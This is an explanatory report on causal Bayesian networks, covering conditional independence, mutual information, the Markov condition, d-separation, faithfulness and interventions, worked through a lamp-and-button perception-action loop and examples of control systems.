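# Causal Bayesian networks and conditional independence in models of agents and their environments over time

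## Background: an agent, an environment and the probabilities that link them

A causal Bayesian network is a probability model represented as a graph. Each node is a variable, each arrow marks a direct influence of one variable on another, and a table for each variable gives its probabilities given the variables that directly influence it. The absent arrows show which variables become irrelevant to which others once an observer knows the values of certain variables.

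Researchers in robotics, artificial life and neighbouring fields use causal Bayesian networks to describe an agent and its environment. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Polani and Moller (2009), in *Models of information processing in the sensorimotor loop*, present the approach as a general framework for agent-environment systems that treats the agent's actions as a natural part of how it gets information. The framework requires some probability, a measure of dependence and some basic terms for graphs.

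### Probability and conditional independence

A random variable is a quantity with a range of possible values and a probability for each. It might record whether a window breaks (1) or stays whole (0). Capital letters stand for variables and lower-case letters for particular values, and every variable here has finitely many values. The joint probability $P(x, y)$ is the probability that $X$ has the value $x$ and $Y$ has the value $y$. The conditional probability of $x$ given $y$ is the share of the cases with $Y = y$ in which $X = x$ as well:

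$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{P(x, y)}{P(y)}$$

$X$ and $Y$ are independent if learning $Y$ never changes the probabilities of $X$, so that $P(x \mid y) = P(x)$ for all values. Conditional independence is the same idea with a third variable in the background. $X$ is independent of $Y$ given $Z$ if, for someone who already knows $Z$, learning $Y$ does not change the probabilities of $X$:

$$P(x \mid y, z) = P(x \mid z)$$

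This must hold for every value of $Z$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) also gives the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's term for it: $Z$ *screens off* $Y$ from $X$.

Two people glimpse the result $Z$ of a fair coin toss. Their reports, $X$ and $Y$, are each correct with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent of each other. Together, $Z$, $X$ and $Y$ have eight possible outcomes.

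| Coin $Z$ | First report $X$ | Second report $Y$ | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | heads | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| heads | heads | tails | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| heads | tails | heads | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| heads | tails | tails | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| tails | heads | heads | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| tails | heads | tails | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| tails | tails | heads | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
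| tails | tails | tails | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

If nothing else is known, the first report is "heads" with probability 0.5. Both reports are "heads" with probability 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34. Dividing this by 0.5, the probability that the second report is "heads", gives 0.68 as the probability that the first is "heads" given that the second is. This is higher than 0.5, so the two reports are dependent, although neither person heard the other.

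If the coin is in plain view and shows heads, the first report is "heads" with probability 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. If the second person also said "heads", the probability is 0.32 / 0.40, which is still 0.8. If the coin shows tails, both calculations give 0.2. The reports are therefore independent given the coin. This depends on the assumption that the two people make mistakes independently. If the same glare misled both of them, one wrong report would make the other more likely to be wrong, even for someone who could see the coin.

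### Dependence in bits

Dependence also comes in degrees, which information theory measures in bits. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) explains that an observer gains one bit each time new knowledge rules out half of the remaining probability. An outcome with probability $p$ therefore carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rarer outcomes carry more. The average over all outcomes of a variable $X$ is its entropy $H(X)$, which measures how uncertain $X$ is before it is observed. For example, the colour of a marble drawn at random has an entropy of 2 bits if there are four equally likely colours. If the colours instead have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the colour is easier to guess and the entropy falls to 1.75 bits.

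Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces the uncertainty about another, on average:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. In the coin example, each report has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the coin is known, a report still has probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves 0.72 bits. The mutual information between coin and report is therefore about 0.28 bits, so a person who is right four times out of five conveys just over a quarter of the information about the toss. The mutual information between the two reports is lower, about 0.10 bits. The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is calculated by the same subtraction, with both entropies conditioned on $Z$. For the two reports given the coin, it is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0.

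Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Unlike correlation, which measures only linear relationships, it measures dependence of any kind, and relabeling the values doesn't change it. It is also symmetric, meaning that $I(X;Y) = I(Y;X)$. The value of 0.28 for the coin and the report is the same in either order, so we can't tell from it which one influences the other, and we need arrows to represent that direction.

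### Graphs, parents and descendants

A directed graph is a set of variables joined by arrows. It is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) if following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill, where an arrow runs from each variable to any variable it helps determine. Whether the gas is connected and the knob's position determine the gas level. The gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame and the presence of meat on the grill determine how well done the meat is.

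A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, so the parents of the flame are the gas level and the igniter. A variable's descendants are the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward, so the descendants of the knob are the gas level, the flame and the state of the meat. Some authors count a variable among its own descendants, but this report does not. Whether an influence is direct depends on which variables the modeller has included. If the modeller leaves out the gas level, the knob becomes a parent of the flame.

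A Bayesian network is a DAG in which every variable has conditional probabilities given its parents. Multiplying these gives the joint probability of any combination of values. In the coin example, the graph has one arrow from the coin to each report, so the probability in each row of the table is the product of the coin's probability and the probability of each report given the coin.

In a causal Bayesian network, each arrow also represents a mechanism by which the parent helps determine the value of the variable it points to. The network can therefore predict the result of an intervention, in which someone sets a variable from outside. For example, a cook might light the grill with kerosene and a match, regardless of the gas level.

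### The perception-action loop

An agent senses its environment and acts on it, and the resulting changes affect what it senses next. This cycle is called the perception-action loop, or sometimes the sensorimotor loop. The thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) traces the concept back at least to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll in 1920. It credits Randall Beer (1995) with a modern formal version based on dynamical systems (equations for how quantities change over time), and Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2004) with the version based on Bayesian networks.

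Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, began by asking how sensors evolve to capture useful information, and found that they often could not separate what an agent senses from what it does. Their paper *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment* cites a study of advanced Tetris players, who rotate a falling block before it is fully visible because this reveals its shape sooner, so the action is part of perceiving. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had earlier measured the information that passes from a controlled system to its controller and back, but had modelled only a single time step. The Hertfordshire group wanted to model any number of steps, so that they could include an action's effect on later sensor readings.

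In *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv use a model with four variables at each time step: the sensor input $S$, the action $A$, the controller's memory $M$, and the rest of the world, written $E$ here for environment and $R$ in their paper. They needed the environment variable to account for what actions do and for how the environment affects the sensors. The environment determines the sensor input. The sensor input and memory together determine both the action and the next memory, and the environment and action together determine the next state of the environment.

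The agent and its environment affect each other in a loop, but the graph stays acyclic because its variables are indexed by time. An action at time $t$ has an arrow to the environment only at time $t+1$, so every arrow either stays within a time step or points forward, and no path returns to the variable it started from. The full graph has a copy of each variable for every time step. Klyubin and colleagues assumed that the pattern of relations in it is time-invariant, so they needed to draw only two consecutive steps. They also assumed that the controller's rule for turning a reading and a memory into an action and a new memory stays fixed.

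In *On the Causal Structure of the Sensorimotor Loop* (2014), Ay and Zahedi remove arrows from the 2004 structure to describe three simpler agents, which show what each part of the loop contributes. Without an arrow from action to world, the agent is a passive observer. If no arrow runs from sensor to controller, the agent acts blindly, which engineers call open-loop control. Without an arrow from the controller's earlier state to its current one, the agent has no memory and can only react to the current reading.

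Later authors have kept the loop but model the agent in different ways. In Ay and Zahedi's model, the current reading first updates the controller's state, and that state alone determines the action. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, also let the action depend on memory alone, but a reading enters memory only at the following step, and the next memory also depends on the last action. They include this last arrow because an agent that acts partly at random learns something from seeing which action it took. They note that the arrow is superfluous when memory fully determines the action. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) compares its own network with several earlier ones and finds that they differ mainly in how they model the agent. These choices matter because different arrows can imply different independences. The running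 example below uses the arrows of the 2004 network.

### The lamp

An agent watches a lamp through a sensor and has a button that switches the lamp. Four variables describe each time $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$. The lamp's state $E_t$ is on or off, and the sensor reading $S_t$ is "on" or "off". The agent's memory $M_t$ holds the previous reading, and its action $A_t$ is to press the button or leave it alone.

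| Variable | Parents | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| $E_0$ | none | on or off, each with probability 0.5 |
| $M_0$ | none | "off" |
| $S_t$ | $E_t$ | matches the lamp with probability 0.8 |
| $A_t$ | $S_t$, $M_t$ | press if reading and memory are both "off"; otherwise leave |
| $M_{t+1}$ | $S_t$, $M_t$ | takes the value of $S_t$ |
| $E_{t+1}$ | $E_t$, $A_t$ | after leaving: same as $E_t$ with probability 0.9; after pressing: the opposite of $E_t$ with probability 0.9 |

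The graph has seven arrows for each step. One runs from $E_t$ to $S_t$. Two run from $S_t$ and $M_t$ to the action $A_t$, and two more run from $S_t$ and $M_t$ to the next memory $M_{t+1}$. The last two run from $E_t$ and $A_t$ to $E_{t+1}$.

Under these rules, $M_t$ has no direct effect on $M_{t+1}$, because the new reading overwrites the old one. The graph still includes an arrow from $M_t$ to $M_{t+1}$ because it is part of the general pattern, and an agent that kept a longer record would need it. There is no arrow from $E_t$ to $A_t$, because the lamp can affect the action only through present or remembered readings.

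In the example, only the lamp and the sensor behave randomly. The agent always follows its rule. So did the simple automata that Klyubin and colleagues evolved in their 2004 experiments, though the researchers described this as an experimental choice, not a limit of the model. $A_t$ records whether the agent presses, not whether the press succeeds, so the one-in-ten chance that a press fails to switch the lamp is part of the probabilities of $E_{t+1}$. For robots, Biehl and colleagues likewise define the action as the signal sent to the motors and count the motors' response as part of the environment.

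In one possible run, the lamp starts off, which has probability 0.5. The sensor correctly reads "off", with probability 0.8. The memory also starts at "off", so the agent presses the button, and the lamp comes on with probability 0.9. The joint probability of these events is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, since the starting memory and the action only add factors of 1. At time 1 the lamp is on and the memory holds "off", the reading from time 0. If the sensor now reads "on", which has probability 0.8, the agent does not press the button. If it wrongly reads "off", the agent has two "off" readings in a row and presses again, and the lamp goes out with probability 0.9.

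## How a directed graph states independence

### The Markov condition

The probability of 0.36 for the lamp's first moments came from multiplying one factor for each variable, and each factor depended only on that variable's parents. This shortcut is correct if the probabilities satisfy the Markov condition: each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. For a variable $X$ with parents $Pa$, and any group $N$ of its other non-descendants, the condition requires that

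$$P(x \mid pa, n) = P(x \mid pa)$$

whenever the combination $pa, n$ has a probability above zero. The action $A_0$, for example, has the parents $S_0$ and $M_0$, and its non-descendants include the lamp's state $E_0$. Someone who knows the reading and the memory therefore learns nothing more about the action by looking at the lamp.

The condition must be stated for non-descendants, because a version for non-children would be false even for the short graph $E_0 \to S_0 \to A_0$. The lamp's state $E_0$ has no parents, and its only child in this graph is the reading $S_0$. The action $A_0$ is not a child of $E_0$, so the "non-children" version would imply that $A_0$ and $E_0$ are independent when nothing else is known. But the agent starts with "off" in memory and presses the button whenever it reads "off", so it presses with probability 0.8 if the lamp is off and 0.2 if the lamp is on. The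 condition exempts all descendants because an influence can pass through a child to more distant descendants.

In their 2004 paper, Klyubin and colleagues exempt any node that is a "parent or successor" from the independence condition. Many texts on graphs use "successor" to mean only a child, but the condition would then fail for the paper's own perception-action loop, so "successor" must mean descendant here.

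### Why the condition is equivalent to a product

Solus (2026), in *Algebraic Implicitization Techniques in the Graphical Models Program*, compares several ways of attaching independences to a graph. One result is that the Markov condition holds exactly when the joint probability is a product with one factor per variable:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid pa_i)$$

To get from the condition to the product, first list the variables so that parents always come before their children. An acyclic graph always allows this. It must contain a variable without parents, because otherwise one could walk backwards along the arrows forever and would eventually return to a variable already visited. Put that variable first, delete it from the graph and repeat. Next, write the joint probability with the chain rule, which is just the definition of conditional probability applied several times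 and holds for any variables in any order:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots P(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1})$$

The variables listed before $X_i$ include all its parents and none of its descendants. By the Markov condition, everything except the parents can therefore drop out of the factor for $X_i$, which leaves $P(x_i \mid pa_i)$. (If some run of earlier values has probability zero, the chain rule's later factors are undefined, but both sides of the product formula are then zero.)

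The reverse direction starts from the product. Pick a variable $X$, take one of its descendants that has no children, and add up the product over all that descendant's values. The descendant appears in only one factor, its own, and the probabilities in that factor sum to 1, so the factor disappears. Some other descendant is now childless. Repeat until no descendants of $X$ remain. With $N$ standing for all the non-descendants other than the parents, what is left has the form

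$$P(x, pa, n) = P(x \mid pa)\; g(pa, n)$$

where $g$ collects the factors of the parents and of $N$. The value $x$ can't appear in $g$, because any variable with $X$ as a parent would be a descendant of $X$. Summing both sides over $x$ gives $P(pa, n) = g(pa, n)$. Dividing by this gives $P(x \mid pa, n) = P(x \mid pa)$, which is the Markov condition.

For the lamp's first time slice and the two variables it leads to, the product is

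$$P(e_0)\,P(m_0)\,P(s_0 \mid e_0)\,P(a_0 \mid s_0, m_0)\,P(m_1 \mid s_0, m_0)\,P(e_1 \mid e_0, a_0)$$

The product needs only 16 numbers, whereas a full joint table for six two-valued variables needs 63, because its 64 probabilities must sum to 1.

### Chains, forks and colliders

The Markov condition covers only independences given a variable's parents. Other independences follow from it, and we can find them by examining the paths between two variables. A path may follow arrows in either direction. Each variable between the ends of a path is part of a chain, a fork or a collider.

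In a chain, $X \to Z \to Y$, the middle variable $Z$ passes the influence of $X$ on to $Y$. Suppose someone who missed the coin toss in the earlier example hears the first report and repeats it, correctly with probability 0.8. The repetition is "heads" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if the coin shows heads, and 0.32 if it shows tails. But given that the first report was "heads", the repetition is "heads" with probability 0.8 whatever the coin shows. The coin and the repetition are therefore dependent, but the first report screens them off from each other.

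A fork, $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$, has a common cause in the middle. The coin and its two reports form a fork. The reports are dependent until an observer sees the coin.

A collider, $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$, behaves the opposite way. Its two causes, $X$ and $Y$, can be independent overall but become dependent when we condition on $Z$. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2026) gives the example of exam grades, which both procrastination and test anxiety can affect. Suppose half of all students procrastinate, half are anxious, the two traits are independent, and a student gets a low grade if either applies. Among all students, the anxious and the calm are equally likely to procrastinate. Among students with low grades, all the calm ones procrastinate, since nothing else could explain their grades, but only half of the anxious ones do.

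Conditioning on a descendant of the collider has the same effect, but weaker. If the school writes home about 80% of low grades and, by mistake, 20% of the others, then among students whose families receive a letter, the probability of being a procrastinator is 0.8 for a calm student and 0.5 for an anxious one.

### d-separation

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, combined these cases into a test called d-separation, short for directed separation. To find out whether a set of variables $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$:

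1. List every path between $X$ and $Y$, following arrows in either direction and visiting no variable twice.
2. Check each variable between the two ends of a path. If it is the middle of a chain or fork, it blocks the path when it belongs to $Z$. If it is a collider, it blocks the path unless it or one of its descendants belongs to $Z$.
3. A single blocking variable closes a path. If every path is closed, $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$.

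A variable can be a collider on one path and the middle of a chain on another, so each path has to be checked separately. In the lamp example, $A_0$ is a collider on $S_0 \to A_0 \leftarrow M_0$ and the middle of a chain on $S_0 \to A_0 \to E_1$.

The table runs the procedure on the lamp's first slice together with $M_1$ and $E_1$.

| Pair | Known | Paths | d-separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E_0$, $A_0$ | $S_0$ | $E_0 \to S_0 \to A_0$ and $E_0 \to S_0 \to M_1 \leftarrow M_0 \to A_0$ closed at $S_0$; $E_0 \to E_1 \leftarrow A_0$ closed at $E_1$ | yes |
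| $E_0$, $M_0$ | nothing | all four contain a collider | yes |
| $E_0$, $M_0$ | $A_0$ | $E_0 \to S_0 \to A_0 \leftarrow M_0$ open | no |
| $S_0$, $E_1$ | nothing | $S_0 \to A_0 \to E_1$ and $S_0 \leftarrow E_0 \to E_1$ open | no |
| $S_0$, $E_1$ | $E_0$, $A_0$ | all three closed | yes |

The third row is the least intuitive. Suppose the memory starts as "on" or "off" with equal probability, instead of always "off", and an observer sees the agent leave the button alone. If the memory held "off", the reading must have been "on", so the lamp is on with probability 0.8. If the memory held "on", the agent would have left the button alone after either reading, so the probability stays at 0.5. The lamp and the memory were independent before the observer saw the action, and seeing it made them dependent.

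A large graph can have too many paths to list in a reasonable time. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1990), in *d-Separation*, gave an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows. It first marks every variable that is in $Z$ or has a descendant there, then searches outwards from $X$ along arrows in both directions, stopping wherever a variable blocks the path. Any variable the search doesn't reach is d-separated from $X$ given $Z$.

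An older method by the statistician Steffen Lauritzen and colleagues is easier to do by hand. The first step is to keep only $X$, $Y$, $Z$ and their ancestors, link any two variables that share a child, and drop the arrowheads, which gives the moral graph. The second is to delete $Z$ and check whether $X$ and $Y$ are still connected. If they aren't, the graph implies that they are independent given $Z$. For $E_0$ and $A_0$ given $S_0$, the moral graph contains those three variables and $M_0$, with a new link between $S_0$ and $M_0$. Deleting $S_0$ leaves $E_0$ with no links, which agrees with the first row of the table.

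### What the test guarantees

d-separation is a test on arrows, and independence is a property of probabilities. Aghamov, Baier and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Properties of Conditional Independence in Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, accordingly distinguish *structural* independence, which depends on the graph alone, from *stochastic* independence, which depends on the numbers too. Two theorems connect them.

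D-separation is sound, meaning that if $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$, then $X$ is independent of $Y$ given $Z$ for every choice of probability tables on that graph. The moral graph gives a short proof. As in the earlier proof, summing the product formula over every variable that the moral graph leaves out removes those variables' factors. Each remaining factor contains one variable and its parents, and the moral graph links all of these to one another. If deleting $Z$ disconnects $X$ from $Y$, no factor contains variables from both sides. The product then splits into one part that involves $X$ and $Z$ and another that involves $Y$ and $Z$, so the two sides are independent for a fixed value of $Z$.

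The d-separation test is complete, meaning that it finds every independence that can be inferred from the graph alone. Geiger and colleagues state the basic version of this result: if $Z$ does not d-separate $X$ from $Y$, at least one choice of tables on the graph makes them dependent given $Z$. Under many other tables, $X$ and $Y$ may still be independent given $Z$ by numerical coincidence.

Meek (1995) proved in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* that such coincidences are exceptional for variables with finitely many values. The 16 numbers of the lamp slice are the coordinates of a point in a 16-dimensional space of possible tables. An independence that d-separation does not imply holds only where those numbers satisfy a polynomial equation, and the solutions form a surface with no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. There are finitely many possible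 independences, so all the surfaces together still have no volume, or Lebesgue measure zero. Tables drawn at random from a smooth distribution would land on one of these surfaces with probability zero. Almost every choice of tables is therefore *faithful* to the graph, meaning that its only independences are those d-separation implies.

Zhang and colleagues have since connected d-separation to mechanisms without using probability. In their model, each variable is a function of its parents and its own unobserved error term. They define separation by how values can propagate through these functions, an idea borrowed from computer security, where a program is secure if changing its secret inputs never alters its public outputs. They proved in the proof assistant Rocq that this definition always agrees with d-separation.

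### What the arrows leave open

A graph restricts the joint distribution only through its missing arrows. If every pair of variables shares an arrow, the product formula is just the chain rule, which every joint distribution satisfies, so the graph rules nothing out. An arrow permits a dependence but doesn't require one, so the lamp's graph is still correct with its unused arrow from $M_0$ to $M_1$.

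Missing arrows have to be checked together, however. Solus describes a case in which $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are copies of one fair coin toss and $X_4$ is a separate toss. In the graph, the only parent of $X_3$ is $X_4$. Checking the missing arrow from $X_1$ to $X_3$ with $X_2$ and $X_4$ held fixed shows no dependence, because $X_2$ already determines $X_3$. The check on $X_2$ passes for the same reason, with $X_1$ held fixed instead. Yet the Markov condition fails, because $X_3$ still depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$ when only $X_4$ is held fixed. The separate checks can pass while the condition fails only if some combinations of values have probability zero, as they do when one variable exactly copies another.

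Different graphs can also imply the same independences. The eight probabilities in the table for the coin and its two reports came from the fork $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$. The chain $X \to Z \to Y$ gives the same table if $X$ is "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, and $Z$ matches $X$ and $Y$ matches $Z$, each with probability 0.8. We therefore could not distinguish the two graphs using any amount of data on these three variables.

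*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders with unlinked parents. The links have to match because some set of other variables d-separates two variables if and only if no arrow links them. These colliders have to match because a collider, unlike any other variable on a path, blocks the path when unknown and opens it when known.

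In the lamp slice, six of the seven arrows point into such colliders ($A_0$, $M_1$ and $E_1$), so reversing any one of them would change the independences. Reversing the seventh, $E_0 \to S_0$, would make the first reading determine the first state of the lamp but leave the independences unchanged. Its direction therefore has to come from knowledge of how lamps and sensors work, or from an intervention. The corresponding arrow at the next step, $E_1 \to S_1$, is not ambiguous, because reversing it would create a new collider at $E_1$.

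### When two influences cancel

The lamp's probabilities are an exception to faithfulness. Two open paths in the graph connect the first reading $S_0$ to the next lamp state $E_1$, one through the action and the other back through the lamp's earlier state. But the reading gives no information about whether the lamp will be on.

After the reading "off", the lamp is off with probability 0.8, and the agent presses the button. The press turns an unlit lamp on with probability 0.9, and fails to turn a lit lamp off with probability 0.1:

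$$P(E_1 = \text{on} \mid S_0 = \text{off}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

After the reading "on", the lamp is on with probability 0.8, and the agent leaves the button alone. A lit lamp stays on with probability 0.9, and an unlit one comes on by itself with probability 0.1:

$$P(E_1 = \text{on} \mid S_0 = \text{on}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

A lamp tends to stay in its current state, so without the agent's response, an "off" reading would make the lamp more likely to be off later. The agent's response exactly cancels this effect.

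If pressing works with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, the figure after "off" becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while the figure after "on" stays at 0.74. In general, let $r$ be the sensor's accuracy, $q$ the probability that an untouched lamp keeps its state, and $p$ the probability that a press works. For a lamp that starts on or off with equal probability, the difference between the two figures is

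$$(2r - 1)(q - p)$$

This is zero only if pressing is exactly as reliable as leaving alone, or if the sensor is no better than guessing. It is a small example of the polynomial equations in Meek's proof. The balance also depends on the lamp being equally likely to start on or off. At time 1 the lamp is on with probability 0.74, so $E_2$ is on with probability 0.84 after the reading "on" and 0.50 after "off".

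The cancellation at the first step also makes $E_1$ independent of each of its direct causes taken alone. The lamp is on at time 1 with probability 0.74 whether it starts on or off, and also whether or not the agent presses. But the two causes together predict $E_1$ with 90% accuracy and supply about 0.36 bits of information about it, because the effect of a press depends on the lamp's current state.

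*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) lists three sources of unfaithfulness: cancelling paths, variables that never vary, and variables that exactly determine one another. The first slice of the lamp has all three. The starting memory is always "off", so it is independent of everything. This also means that the reading, the action and the next memory each determine the other two. For instance, $S_0$ is certain given $M_1$, so it is independent of $E_0$ despite the arrow between them.

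This is a serious problem for recovering the graph from data. Verma and Pearl's procedure links two variables only if no set of other variables makes them independent. Applied to the exact probabilities of the lamp's first slice, it would find no links among the six variables. It would miss the links to $E_1$ because of cancellation, and the rest because the memory is constant and some variables are exact copies of others.

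### Reading a graph off a well-controlled system

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often real systems come close to such exceptions. Boeken and colleagues extended the argument that exceptions are rare beyond Meek's finite tables. They showed that, for any graph and almost any type of variable, every unfaithful network has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and a faithful network stays faithful under small enough changes. In their example of exact cancellation, an open window signals a thermostat to turn up the heating, which exactly offsets the cold air. Their result implies that an arbitrarily small change to the system can break this offset.

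But with finite data, an investigator can't distinguish a very weak dependence from none. Meek suggested that near violations were the more interesting problem for learning from data. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common near violations are in networks of normally distributed variables with linear influences. They generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1, and looked for correlations that the graph permits but fall below a threshold. Among graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, about 90% had at least one such correlation below 0.01, and nearly all had one below 0.1. The arrow strengths that cancel exactly form surfaces with no volume, but these surfaces are numerous and curved, so a large part of the space of possible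 strengths lies close to one of them.

Those simulations still drew the strengths at random. In a control system, a designer or natural selection has chosen them for a purpose, and the purpose is usually to stop disturbances from having an effect. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that such systems violate faithfulness as a matter of course. One of the simulated examples is a controller that tries to hold a quantity $P$ at zero while a slowly varying disturbance $D$ pushes it around. The controller's output $O$ changes at a rate proportional to the error, and $P$ is the sum of $O$ and $D$. The simulation gave these correlations, of which Kennaway treats any below about 0.05 in size as indistinguishable from zero:

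| Pair | Direct influence? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output $O$ and controlled quantity $P$ | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance $D$ and controlled quantity $P$ | yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance $D$ and output $O$ | no, only through $P$ | −0.999 |

An investigator who inferred the arrows from correlations would get this system backwards. The pattern persists when the controller's settings change, unlike the lamp's cancellation. This is because the output accumulates the error over time, so the error is proportional to the output's rate of change, and a quantity that stays within bounds has no long-run correlation with its own rate of change. The correlation between $D$ and $P$ is weak because the controller works, and a better controller would make it weaker.

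Kennaway's evidence against d-separation is limited. The simulated loop has arrows in both directions between $O$ and $P$, so its graph is not acyclic, and a correlation near zero does not prove independence. The hidden dependence also reappears when $D$, the disturbance, is held fixed, because the correlation between $O$ and $P$ is then 1. Similarly, the action in the lamp example looked irrelevant until the lamp's earlier state was taken into account. But outside a simulation, nobody can measure every disturbance. When Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the correlation between $P$ and the sum of the output and the measured disturbance fell from 1 to 0.13.

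Soundness is unaffected, so someone who knows the graph can rely on every independence it implies, however good the controller is. Inferring a missing arrow from an independence in the data is risky, most of all for agents that are good at their task. Kennaway recommends deliberately disturbing a variable in such systems. If the variable barely moves when it should, something is probably controlling it, and the next step is to look for what else changes to compensate.

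## What makes the network causal

A Bayesian network is causal if its arrows correctly predict the effects of interventions as well as the probabilities of observations. Reversing the arrow from the lamp's first state $E_0$ to the first reading $S_0$ changes none of the probabilities that an observer can measure, but it does change the predicted effect of an intervention. Suppose an engineer unplugs the sensor and feeds the agent a steady "off" signal. If the lamp determines the reading, the lamp is still on with probability 0.5. If the reading determined the lamp, the same data would imply a probability of only 0.2.

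### Interventions and the truncated product

An intervention sets a variable through a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to picture this process. The philosopher James Woodward treats it as an extra cause that operates independently of the variables in the model, like the coin flip that decides who receives the drug in a clinical trial. The other way, following David Lewis, is to imagine a minor "miracle" that changes that one variable.

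An experimenter who presses the button whenever the lamp looks dark is not intervening in this sense, because the lamp's state still influences the button. The lamp would be on after 90% of those presses, but after only 50% if the experimenter flipped a coin to decide when to press.

An intervention on $A$ makes its old factor in the product formula irrelevant. The truncated product formula, which Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, use to define interventions, deletes that factor and keeps the rest:

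$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid do(A = a)) = \prod_{X_i \neq A} P(x_i \mid pa_i)$$

This applies to combinations in which $A$ has the chosen value $a$, and all other combinations have probability zero. On the graph, the arrows into $A$ disappear and the arrows out of it stay. If someone sets the lamp's button to "press" at time 0, the product becomes

$$P(e_0)\,P(m_0)\,P(s_0 \mid e_0)\,P(m_1 \mid s_0, m_0)\,P(e_1 \mid e_0, \text{press})$$

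The missing factor is $P(a_0 \mid s_0, m_0)$, the agent's rule. An experimenter could leave each of the six variables alone or set it to either of its two values, which makes $3^6 = 729$ possible experiments, including the one that sets none of them. The same 16 numbers are enough to predict the results of all 729.

Interventions also let us define each arrow separately. $X$ is a parent of $Y$ if changing $X$ changes the distribution of $Y$ when we hold all the other variables fixed at some values. With the lamp set to off at time 0, pressing the button raises the probability that the lamp is on at time 1 from 0.1 to 0.9, so the arrow from $A_0$ to $E_1$ fits this definition. The definition excludes the unused arrow from $M_0$ to $M_1$.

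### Seeing a press and setting a press

An observer who sees the agent press the button at time 0 learns that the sensor read "off", since the agent presses after no other reading. The lamp was therefore off with probability 0.8, and its chance of being on at time 1 is the one calculated earlier for an "off" reading:

$$P(E_1 = \text{on} \mid A_0 = \text{press}) = P(E_1 = \text{on} \mid S_0 = \text{off}) = 0.74$$

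If someone sets the button from outside, the press reveals nothing about the reading. Summing the truncated product over $M_1$, $S_0$ and $M_0$ removes their factors, and the lamp's first state keeps its original probabilities:

$$P(E_1 = \text{on} \mid do(A_0 = \text{press})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.50$$

The table adds the results for an observer who also knows the reading. Each entry is the probability that the lamp is on at time 1.

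| Reading $S_0$ | Agent presses by its own rule | Button set to "press" | Button set to "leave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "off" | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| "on" | never happens | 0.26 | 0.74 |

After an "off" reading, pressing the button raises the probability from 0.26 to 0.74, and after an "on" reading, it lowers the probability by the same amount. The top row shows 0.50 for both settings because these effects cancel on average: a press reverses the lamp's state, and the lamp is equally likely to start on or off.

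Seeing and setting differ when the reading is unknown because the lamp's first state influences both the agent's action and the lamp's next state. Statisticians call an unobserved common cause of this kind a confounder. For someone who knows the reading, seeing and setting agree. The ordinary product and the truncated one differ only by the factor $P(a_0 \mid s_0, m_0)$. Once the action's parents have known values, this factor is the same number in every remaining combination, so it cancels when we divide to get a conditional probability. (The starting memory is always "off", so knowing the reading is enough.)

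Schulte and Poupart prove in general that seeing a variable's value and setting it give the same probabilities whenever the known variables include all of that variable's parents. The proof requires the deleted factor to be above zero, because conditioning on an event with zero probability is undefined. The agent never presses after reading "on", so watching it can't produce the 0.26 in the bottom row, which has to come from an intervention or from knowledge of how the button works.

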